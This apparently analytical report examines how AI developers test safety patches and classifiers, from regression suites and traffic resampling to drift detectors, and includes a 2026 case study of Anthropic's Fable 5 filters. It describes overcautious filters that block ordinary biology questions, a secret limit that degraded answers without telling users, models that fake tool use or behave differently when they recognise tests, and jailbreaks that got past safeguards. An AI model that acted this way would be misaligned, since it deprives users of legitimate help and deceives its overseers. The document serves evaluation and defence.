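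The hate scores are even harder to compare. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the score fell by 7.5 points in the April card but rose by 5.7 points in the July card. Between the two cards, OpenAI merged hate with harassment, yet the older models' scores in the merged category are identical to their old scores for hate alone, so the row may compare results from two different tests. A developer can avoid this problem by running both model versions at the same time, on the same prompts, with the same settings and grader.

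Small losses can add up unnoticed in safety scores, just as they can in false positive rates. On prompts about sexual content involving minors, the May 2026 update raised GPT-5.5 Instant's score from 82.9% to 99.1%. The June update scored 93.9%, and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.2%. OpenAI found no significant difference between the last two, but over both releases the score had fallen 6.9 points from its May level. Comparing each new release with the same older version would make such a decline easier to see.

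Automated graders can make a patch look like a regression when safety hasn't changed. Suppose that 950 of a model's 1,000 replies are safe, both before and after a patch. The grader catches 90% of the unsafe replies and wrongly fails 2% of the safe ones, so it counts 64 failures. If the patched model words its safe replies in a way that makes the grader wrongly fail 5% of them, the count rises to about 93. The score falls by almost three points although the model is exactly as safe as before. Grader errors distort the comparison less when they affect both versions equally.

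A reviewer can check the grader without reading every reply, because McNemar's test depends only on the prompts whose results changed. For patch A, that means reading both versions' replies to 45 prompts. This check would miss replies that the grader misjudged in both versions, so the reviewer should also read a random sample of the rest.

Apparent improvements need review as well as apparent regressions. Google checks the content its tests flag and found that the regressions were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. OpenAI investigated a hate score that had fallen. If a company corrects the grader only when a result looks bad, errors that make the new model look better remain and bias the final comparison.

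The test itself can also be faulty. OpenAI stopped using two tests of whether a model's reasoning reveals its behaviour because the grading was unreliable. It also revised Astra's HealthBench scores after finding that it had misconfigured the test.

### Training on the suite and saturation

A suite loses its value if the developer trains on its prompts, because the model may then pass only by memorising them. This is a particular risk with prompts from past findings, which are useful both for training the patch and for checking later that the failure hasn't returned. The developer can train on some variants of each finding and keep the others for the suite. Choosing among candidate patches by their scores on the suite also makes the suite a less independent test, as with the thresholds that Anthropic tuned on OR-Bench.

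OpenAI kept one attacking model out of Astra's training and had it write half the prompts in Astra's fixed jailbreak set. It reports only combined scores for the two halves, such as 98.2% for severe biology and 91.5% for cybersecurity. Even if Astra withstood every attack in the other half, these scores mean it withstood at least 96.4% of the unfamiliar model's biology attacks and 83.0% of its cybersecurity attacks. Astra's resistance therefore extends to attacks from a model it didn't train against.

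The comparison with older models is less fair because OpenAI built the set from attacks designed to beat them, so they were bound to score badly. The same problem affects any suite built from prompts that the old version failed. If a model fails a prompt half the time and the developer adds the prompt after seeing one failure, an unchanged model will pass it half the time in the next test. The developer could mistake that for an improvement unless it also reruns the old version.

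A suite is saturated when current models score close to 100%. Saturated tests have little room to show improvement, and developers tend to replace them, as OpenAI did with its original safety tests and with two tests of whether hidden instructions in a document or tool can hijack a model. But a saturated test can still show a regression. Three OpenAI models in a row scored close to 100% in the extremism category before the score fell to 92.5%. If OpenAI had dropped the category, its card would not have shown the decline.

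## Testing on real traffic before and after release

A regression suite can show that a patch made a model worse on particular prompts, but not how often users will run into the problem. To estimate that, developers need ordinary traffic. They can replay past conversations through a new model, run a new filter on live conversations without acting on its results, or release a change to a few users at a time.

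### Why fixed sets don't predict rates in use

OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks from conversations that its models had handled badly. GPT-5.5 broke the harassment policy on 17.8% of the harassment prompts in that set. This is more than 300 times the rate OpenAI estimated for a more typical mix of conversations, where it expected the model to break the same policy in 0.056% of its replies.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether failure rates on hard prompts rise and fall with failure rates in real use, using OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the hard prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

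Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that hand-written and adversarial prompts can also be too narrow or easy to recognise as tests. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of conversations from coding, exam-style and misbehaviour tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. None of those tests measured refusals, and refusal tests that use prompts from real chats may be harder for a model to recognise.

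### Resampling past conversations

Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested it by resampling, which means having a new model write a new final reply to past conversations. The conversations came from users of its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI removed identifying details from them first. An automated grader then labelled the new replies, which produced the 0.056% estimate for harassment. The test didn't include the filters that stop some replies, so OpenAI expects the real rate to be lower.

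The method needs many conversations because violations are rare. At a rate of 0.056%, it takes about 180,000 replies to collect the roughly 100 violations needed for a fairly precise estimate. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including it.

OpenAI calls the method experimental and reports several sources of bias. User requests change over time, as do the company's tools for processing and grading conversations. The conditions in which the original model replied are also difficult to recreate. OpenAI checked for these problems by having GPT-5.4 rewrite its own replies. The resulting rates should have matched GPT-5.4's rates in production, but some differed considerably.

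A developer could try to correct for this bias. Suppose the old model breaks a rule in 40 of every 100,000 real replies but in only 20 of every 100,000 resampled ones. If the new model breaks it in 30 per 100,000 resampled replies, doubling that rate gives a forecast of 60 per 100,000 real ones. This works only if the bias is the same for both models. When OpenAI measured fabricated facts, it suspected that the bias differed between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, because removing identifying details may have caused false alarms that affected the two models differently.

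Resampling is even harder when the model uses tools, because a reply may depend on files or websites that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. For coding tasks, OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools' responses, using the original conversation and the code as it stood at the time. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.4 to pick the real conversation from pairs of one real and one simulated, it was right only 52.5% of the time.

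### How accurate the forecasts are

The GPT-5.5 system card mentions earlier research in which OpenAI could predict whether a rate would rise very sharply. Williams and colleagues later published a more detailed test, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about the use of tools, and compared the forecasts with the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they used a method that OpenAI had improved after the model's release.

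For changes by a factor of at least 1.5, resampling predicted the correct direction 92% of the time in the categories that the hard prompts also covered, and 84% of the time across all tracked categories.

It was less successful at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, the team compared resampling with two simpler forecasts, one based on scores on the hard prompts and one that assumed each rate would be the same as the previous model's. The table shows how often resampling came closer to the real rate.

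| Change in the real rate | Resampling beat the hard prompts | Resampling beat assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 4 of 4 categories | 8 of 11 categories |
| By less than that | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All categories | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

Overall, resampling was no better than assuming no change. That assumption did well because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to its predecessor's, while resampling has biases even when a rate is stable. But assuming no change can never reveal a regression, so the results on larger changes matter more for testing a patch. Those results are only modest evidence for resampling, because a method no better than chance would win at least 8 of 11 comparisons about 11% of the time.

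The forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecast of no change would probably correlate well too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Resampling predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test environment and the product. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since replaced the part of the system they suspect caused most of the problem.

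The traffic came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excluded business customers, developers and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not apply to them. The study tracked prohibited content and misaligned actions, but not over-refusal. OpenAI says the method could forecast any property of a model's behaviour, but its accuracy for over-refusal remains untested.

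Outside researchers can resample public conversations instead of production traffic. When the team used WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent production traffic. The WildChat estimates were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, which is better than chance but too unreliable for deciding whether to release a patch.

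### Running a filter in shadow

A developer can test a new filter on live conversations because the filter doesn't have to write replies. In a shadow deployment, the filter scores real traffic and records what it would have blocked, without blocking anything.

Anthropic used this method to test a filter called Constitutional Classifiers++ on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter's first check, a linear probe that calculates a weighted sum of the numbers inside Claude as Claude processes each token. The probe adds very little computation because Claude already computes those numbers. In an example based on Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

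If the probe's score is high enough, a stronger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also checks the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Positive scores indicate harm and negative ones safety. For example, if the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, so the classifier's score outweighs the probe's. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

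During the shadow run, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or 500 in every million. Those flags include any correct ones. If 100 in every million queries were harmful and the system caught them all, the other 400 flags were mistakes.

The rate for scientists may also be higher than the average. In separate tests, the probe by itself flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. The stronger classifier should correct some of these errors, but the 0.05% figure doesn't show how many remain.

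### Comparing Constitutional Classifiers++ with earlier filters

Cunningham and colleagues compared the new system with three others. They counted a vulnerability as serious if one attack method got answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production queries refused |
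|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier followed by a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% figure is a share of the compute the older filter used, not of the compute needed to run Claude. If the older filter added 23.7% to Claude's compute, as Anthropic reported in 2025, the new one adds about 0.8%. Most of the saving comes from using the probe for the first check. In the two-classifier system, the small classifier screened all the traffic and accounted for about 77% of the system's compute.

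Constitutional Classifiers++ had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, about 0.005 per 1,000 attempts compared with 0.019 for the older design. But that rate is based on a single vulnerability, which testers found after 30 hours. If the two systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards between the tests. For these reasons, the table is only weak evidence that the new system is harder to break, though it is good evidence that the system costs much less.

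The paper contrasts two refusal rates that Anthropic measured differently, the 0.38% it reported in 2025 and the new 0.05%, which together suggest a fall of 87%. The earlier figure was the increase in refusals, in percentage points, when Anthropic added classifiers to a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. The new one is the share of all Sonnet 4.5 queries that the filter flagged during a month.

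The 0.073% in the table is a better baseline, because Anthropic measured its own version of the older design on production traffic. The new system's 0.05% is just under a third lower. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the paper's main text says the 0.05% comes from the month-long shadow run, while an appendix says the refusal rates come from the first week after deployment. Two of the other systems refused fewer queries than the new one, so Anthropic accepted a few more refusals in exchange for a filter that needs much less compute.

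A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by running the old and new filters on the same traffic at the same time. Suppose that in a million queries the old filter flags 700, the new one flags 500, and both flag 400 of the same queries. The new filter would release 300 queries that the old one blocked and block 100 that the old one allowed. Reviewers can read those 400 disagreements in a day or so and learn whether the new filter releases the right queries.

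Reading the cases where the filters disagree won't reveal attacks that both miss. A shadow run also can't show how people respond to being blocked, since a legitimate user might give up and an attacker might reword the request until it gets through.

### Releasing a change in stages

To see those responses, the developer has to let the filter act. In ordinary software development, a company often releases a change to a small share of users first, compares them with everyone else, and expands the release if nothing goes wrong. It sets limits for acceptable results beforehand so that nobody can explain away a bad one, and keeps the old version ready for a rollback.

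Suppose a developer gives a new filter to a random 1% of users, who send 100,000 requests a day. If it blocks 0.05% of requests, as the old filter did, it will block about 50 a day. The developer decides to roll back if the count reaches 75 on the first day. The chance of a rollback is less than 1 in 1,000 if the block rate is unchanged and more than 99% if it has doubled. The true chance of a false alarm is somewhat higher because blocks cluster among certain users, such as chemists.

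Comparing both groups in the same week matters because rates also change for reasons unrelated to the patch. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to system prompts may explain some of that variation. Comparing last week with this week could lead developers to blame the patch for an ordinary fluctuation or miss a real regression.

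A staged release is much worse at showing whether the patch stops more attacks. If 1,000 of the 10 million daily requests are harmful, the 1% test group sends about ten. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% would stop one more harmful request in that group every two or three days, and the developer would have to find the missed requests to measure the change. The other 99% of users would still have the old filter and its known gap. A developer may therefore reasonably release an urgent fix to everyone at once and use stages for a patch that loosens a filter.

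This procedure comes from general software practice, but AI developers have described parts of it for whole models. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5, though hand-picked partners are not a random sample of users. In April 2025, it rolled GPT-4o back to an earlier version. It also paused internal use of a new model after the model took actions that users didn't want. OpenAI turned these failures into tests and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in real use.

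Anthropic tested its filters on real traffic in a shadow run and measured their refusal rates in the first week after deployment. Its reports of these tests don't describe a gradual release or a limit that would trigger a rollback.

### When traffic changes after release

A filter that passes all these tests can still get worse as its inputs change. Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that probes like the one in Anthropic's filter can fail on long inputs. One possible reason is that a long text can dilute the effect of a harmful passage. If a probe averages its scores over the whole text, a harmful passage of 100 tokens accounts for half of the scores in a 200-token message but only 0.5% in a 20,000-token document. A probe that uses the highest score avoids this problem, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm.

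Cunningham and colleagues average their probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, so an isolated spike has less effect. But they cut the test conversations to 20,000 tokens when they compared probes, so those results don't show how well the probes would work on longer inputs, which users may send more often as models improve.

Weekly retraining can help a filter keep up with new attacks, but labels for recent traffic take time to collect. Before those labels are available, drift detectors check for signs of change, such as an unusual pattern in the filter's scores.

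### Detecting drift from the filter's scores

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a detector that compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with scores from an earlier period. It calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x)\right|$$

where *F*(*x*) is the share of scores at or below *x*. If 95% of the earlier scores were below 0.2 but only 80% of the recent ones are, *D* is at least 0.15. The detector sounds an alarm when *D* exceeds a limit set on unchanged traffic.

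Leong ran 800 tests with four classifiers and five kinds of change, including paraphrased prompts and a mixture of languages. In 86.8% of them, the detector raised an alarm after the change and none on a matching stream without the change. It eventually raised an alarm in every test, so the other 13.2% involved false alarms rather than missed changes. On unchanged streams of 500 prompts, the false alarm rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

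These tests were much easier than detecting new attacks in real use. Each stream switched suddenly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, whereas on a real service only a small share of traffic is likely to change. If a share *m* of prompts changes, the underlying gap *D* can grow by at most *m*. A new attack that makes up 1 in 10,000 requests can therefore raise *D* by no more than 0.0001, which is far too little to notice in a few hundred scores. In a simulation with constant low-level attacks, Leong's detector caught them 80% of the time only once they made up 20% of traffic. Methods that add up small changes over time lowered this share to 4%, but their false alarm rates on mixed traffic were inconsistent.

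The detector also misses an attack that makes harmful prompts score like harmless ones. In 40 runs using 22 prompts that had fooled a classifier this way, it missed the attack in 38.

On a service handling 10 million requests a day, a 2% chance of a false alarm for every 500 requests would produce about 400 false alarms a day. That would be a serious burden, so the developer would need larger samples or stricter limits. Varied traffic makes the problem worse. When Leong added harmless creative writing, code and long conversations, one classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the detector on the mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%.

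Leong's paper is a single-author preprint with nineteen corrections to its previous version, although the main detection rate changed only from 86.6% to 86.8%. The paper measures changes in a classifier's scores rather than its accuracy, and a classifier may still work well on new traffic that it scores differently.

### Estimating the filter's mistakes

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) train probes on a classifier's internal activations to estimate whether each decision breaks the developer's policy. One probe checks decisions to allow an item and another checks decisions to block it, since the two kinds of error have different causes. A sustained rise in suspected errors triggers an alarm.

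The method was tested on Meta's Llama Guard 3 by gradually adding ten categories of harm that the probes had not seen in training. It raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of traffic. By then, about 420 items from that category would have arrived. The method also gave 14 false alarms in 90 runs on unchanged traffic (15.6%).

A simpler detector that used only the classifier's scores also caught all 100 changes. It was slightly slower, typically raising an alarm when the new category made up 13.4% of traffic, but it gave no false alarms in 90 runs. For detection alone, it may be the better choice.

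The probes can also correct the classifier's decisions, so the developer can respond to an alarm without retraining the classifier. After each alarm, Sandoval and Topcu labelled a few hundred recent items and updated the probes. In 79 of 100 cases, the updated system came within five percentage points of its earlier performance, both in catching harmful items and in avoiding wrongful blocks. But this count overstates how often the update helped, because in 35 of the 79 cases it didn't increase the share of harmful items caught. The median improvement across the 79 was only 1.4 points.

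Recalibrating a detector on recent traffic can also make it treat attacks as normal. Sandoval and Topcu ran five series in which one new category followed another, and updated the detector's reference traffic after each repair. Two of the series ended with a new category that set off no alarm. Without an alarm, nobody labels the traffic, so the developer can't tell whether the filter is handling it well. Reviewing a random sample on a fixed schedule would supply some labels even when no detector raises an alarm.

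## The Claude Fable 5 filters from June to August 2026

Anthropic changed the filters on Claude Fable 5 four times between June and September 2026. It made the first two changes under public and government pressure. The other two loosened filters that it had deliberately made too strict.

| Date | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches | Broad filters, plus a hidden limit on AI development |
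| 10–11 June | Anthropic drops the hidden limit | Users see when the safeguard acts |
| 12 June | The US imposes export controls | Anthropic suspends all access |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | A new cybersecurity classifier blocks more |
| 7 August | Anthropic patches the biology filter | Far fewer questions go to a weaker model |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 launches | The cybersecurity filter allows more defensive work |

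### The launch filters

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations and Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 had filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor). Anthropic set the filters conservatively to release the model sooner. In its apps, it sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, and notified the user.

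At launch, Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic published this figure on the day of release, so the figure can reflect little use by the general public. It also counts both correct and wrongful blocks, and it could be low even if the filters blocked heavily in one subject. For example, if 4% of sessions concerned biology and all of them triggered the filters, along with 1% of the other sessions, the overall rate would still be just under 5%.

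An outside test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, suggests the blocks were about that uneven. The tester gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 questions from the MMLU exam set. Opus 4.8 answered all of them, but Fable 5's filter blocked 43.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
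| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The blocked questions included one on natural selection in giraffes and one on how long muscles take to replenish an energy store after hard exercise. The tester used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where each block appeared as an error and no weaker model answered instead. Such an error can halt a longer automated job.

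The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects the tester chose. The test was also small, covered one product at one time and used the first 15 questions in each set instead of a random sample. The biology result is still informative, because a filter that blocked fewer than about 82% of such questions would have had less than a 5% chance of blocking all 15. The filter blocked school biology more often than virology, which the tester emphasizes, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

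These results fit Anthropic's later statement that it had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined the company a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the earlier Fable 5, tested without filters or a system prompt, refused only 0.01% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Retraining the model to refuse less would therefore have done almost nothing for the people who complained.

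### What the strict filters gained

Anthropic accepted the extra blocks in return for protection against misuse, and published several tests of that protection. It said at launch that a bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 shows that those hours were spent in a public contest against Opus 4.8 with a similar filter. Participants couldn't fully automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A private contest against Fable 5 itself received only 2,000 submissions, none successful.

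The same system card predicts that the filters would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. UK AISI took only a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single exchanges. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get through several steps of a longer task, but they could not reliably complete a whole one. The prediction was wrong for single exchanges, but it held for complete long tasks during this short test. UK AISI warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to an unfamiliar kind of test.

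The clearest evidence that the strict filters helped comes from a test in which Anthropic's internal automated attacker attempted a set of short hacking tasks using several models with their usual safeguards. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, but only 5% with Fable 5. Most of the tasks were simple, so the result may not carry over to a skilled person attempting a more ambitious attack.

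Anthropic also began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It said the data would help it find false positives and new jailbreaks, and that it would not use the data to train new Claude models.

### The hidden limit on AI development

Another safeguard covered requests for help developing advanced AI models, such as building the systems that train them. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less useful without telling users. It was concerned about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards. The original system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

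Researchers objected within hours. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the secret loss of access "appalling". She also quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, describing the policy as "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would instead fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as with flagged requests on cybersecurity and biology. It also warned that users might see more false positives.

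Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's reason for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording blocked requests and seeing which ones get through, so it also has to catch the reworded versions, many of which look like harmless requests. A hidden safeguard reveals less, so Anthropic could aim it at a narrower set of requests and, it said, ship it quickly with very few false positives.

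The explanation is plausible, but secrecy also hides a safeguard's mistakes. A researcher who received a weakened answer by mistake would probably blame the model and have no reason to report the safeguard. Outsiders also couldn't check the claim about false positives. The 0.03% estimate covers all affected traffic, whether or not Anthropic was right to limit it, so it can't be used to work out the false positive rate. A determined competitor could still have noticed the weaker answers by comparing them with another model's.

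Neither the apology nor the later explanation includes an estimate of how much false positives would rise as a result of making the safeguard visible. Anthropic changed its policy on what to tell users, which was not strictly a safety patch because the hidden limit had worked as intended. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

### The Amazon report and the suspension

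Users complained that the filters blocked too much, but the US government imposed export controls on 12 June based on evidence that they had blocked too little. In the Amazon researchers' tests, Fable 5 had identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Willison's *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* quotes Anthropic as saying that the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. A script Willison had left running lost access to Fable 5 at 9:59 pm.

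The order cited national security authorities but, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the concern. The company understood that officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Willison also quotes an Axios report in which an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". This suggests that officials felt Anthropic had dismissed their worries, but it is a single anonymous remark and not an official statement of the government's case.

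Anthropic tested whether other models could do the same work. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The jailbreak would therefore probably rate CJS-0 on the severity scale that Anthropic later drafted.

This is good evidence that the output in the report was not dangerous in itself. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which the researchers had tested on code with known or deliberately planted flaws. If every model can find a flaw, finding it doesn't show whether the technique would unlock the abilities that only Fable 5 has. A direct test would apply the technique to flaws that the unfiltered Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such abilities, but doesn't describe such a test.

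Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and said Anthropic was not paying her. She concluded that Fable 5 had done ordinary defensive work, as it should. She thought removing this ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs and checking the repairs. Willison, a software developer, agreed with her and feared that non-technical officials would ban any model that could help people secure their code.

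Moussouris's argument is about what the filter should block, while the government was apparently concerned that someone had got past it, and both could be right. Anthropic concedes that the researchers reached something the filter was set to block, but describes this as a task within the safety margin that was unlikely to be dangerous. Officials might reasonably have worried about what else could get through, especially three days after the launch of a model whose unfiltered version Anthropic itself considered too risky for the public. It is harder to see why they needed to cut off every foreign national at once, when a week or two of testing could have answered much of that worry.

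### The June patch

Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier. The company said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model might give information too vague to help an attacker.

The figure covers only the attack that prompted the patch. Anthropic doesn't report how many prompts it tried or whether it reworded them, so it could have simply replayed the original attack. As in the *Rapid Response* experiment, the patch may work less well on altered attacks.

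A 99% block rate also offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of getting through at least once in 69 attempts. That matters less if the successful attempts really do produce only vague answers, and less still if Anthropic bans the account first.

The extra false alarms during routine coding are broadly what Moussouris had predicted. Anthropic gives no rate for them, so outsiders can't weigh the patch's drawbacks against its benefits. By Anthropic's account the benefit was small, since the reported technique had given attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, and the clearest gain for users may have been that Fable 5 became available again.

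According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". An outside test is valuable, particularly from a government body with no commercial interest in the result, but Anthropic is the source for the verdict and doesn't say how long the researchers tested or what they tried. The verdict is also weak evidence for the patch itself, because it applies to both the safeguards that the Amazon researchers had bypassed and the ones that replaced them.

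The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. If it keeps that promise and the government publishes its results, outsiders will have better evidence about future patches than they had about this one.

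### The August patch to the biology filter

The patch of 7 August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The company had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, with comments from internal and outside experts.

This was probably a large improvement for most people with biology questions. The launch filter had caught almost every biology question, so a cut of 85% suggests that roughly 15% still went to a weaker model, if the mix of questions stayed the same. Some of those blocks are intentional, such as those on virology. The remaining wrongful blocks also did less harm to users than in June, because flagged biology questions now went to Opus 5, which is more capable than Opus 4.8, the model that had answered them before.

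Anthropic says the classifier learned to make finer distinctions, but a higher threshold could have reduced fallbacks just as much. If the old filter had sent 10,000 requests to the weaker model, including 200 that Anthropic wanted to block, two very different replacements could both have achieved the reported cut.

| | More accurate filter | Filter with a higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Requests still sent to the weaker model | 1,500 | 1,500 |
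| Reduction in fallbacks | 85% | 85% |
| Requests caught, of the 200 Anthropic wants to block | 200 | 120 |
| Harmless requests still caught | 1,300 | 1,380 |

The second filter misses 40% of the requests it was built to stop, yet the headline would be the same. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on dangerous research, so such a poor result is unlikely. But the announcement gives no catch rate, and "generally" could mean 99% or 90%.

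The difference between those rates matters a great deal for biological weapons. Anthropic believes Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help, and notes that such people know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. A test of the patch would therefore need disguised requests as well as obvious ones. Anthropic could publish the catch rates for both without releasing the requests.

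Outsiders can check the other half of the claim more easily, by putting the same 15 high-school biology questions to the new filter. An 85% cut would leave about two blocked. The cut should be larger than average for such basic questions, so even two blocks would be a little disappointing.

### Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that medical and biology questions would have 85% fewer interventions. This figure almost certainly refers to the August improvement rather than a second cut, because the Fable 5.1 system card says the new model has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

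The cybersecurity filter changed more. It now lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocks searching compiled programs for them, where the source code is usually unavailable, because Anthropic considers such searches more useful to attackers. It also still blocks the development of working exploits.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributes part of the fall to the new permission to search source code for vulnerabilities. The figure is hard to interpret because it combines a patch with a policy change. The July policy blocked searches for vulnerabilities that other models could also find, but only as a safety margin, so allowing those searches corrects a known error. Allowing users to search source code for vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find is a policy change.

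The baseline for the 60% is also unclear. The system card compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 at launch, while the announcement says only "than before". If the comparison is with the filter that returned in July, some of the improvement may come from removing blocks that the June patch added.

The new policy lets Fable 5.1 identify vulnerabilities in source code for anyone, which is mainly what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. It also lets the model write inputs that demonstrate a flaw, although it is less clear whether the policy would cover the code in the Amazon report. About two months after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was therefore allowing much of what the June patch was built to stop. This supports Moussouris's view that the researchers' work was defensive, but it doesn't show that the patch was pointless in June, when Anthropic had to satisfy the government before it could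 restore access.

For this update, Anthropic published evidence on both kinds of error. Fable 5.1's filter reached the maximum score on a test of harmful cybersecurity requests, so the looser policy didn't cause an obvious loss of protection, though a test with a perfect score can't reveal a small one. The filter blocked significantly less than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's, on a sample of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 traffic that a language model had judged purely defensive. This comparison is more informative than the 60% because it leaves out vulnerability discovery and focuses on work that Anthropic had always meant to allow.

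After Anthropic revised its automated attack test and reran it on both models, the attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours attacking the new filters and did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it got an exploit, but only with help from a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, which would make these cases much less serious, but it doesn't report having tested this.

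Trajectory Labs also found no universal jailbreak in 74 hours of searching, but that is too little time to rule one out. Anthropic claims only that it has no evidence of a jailbreak at the critical level.
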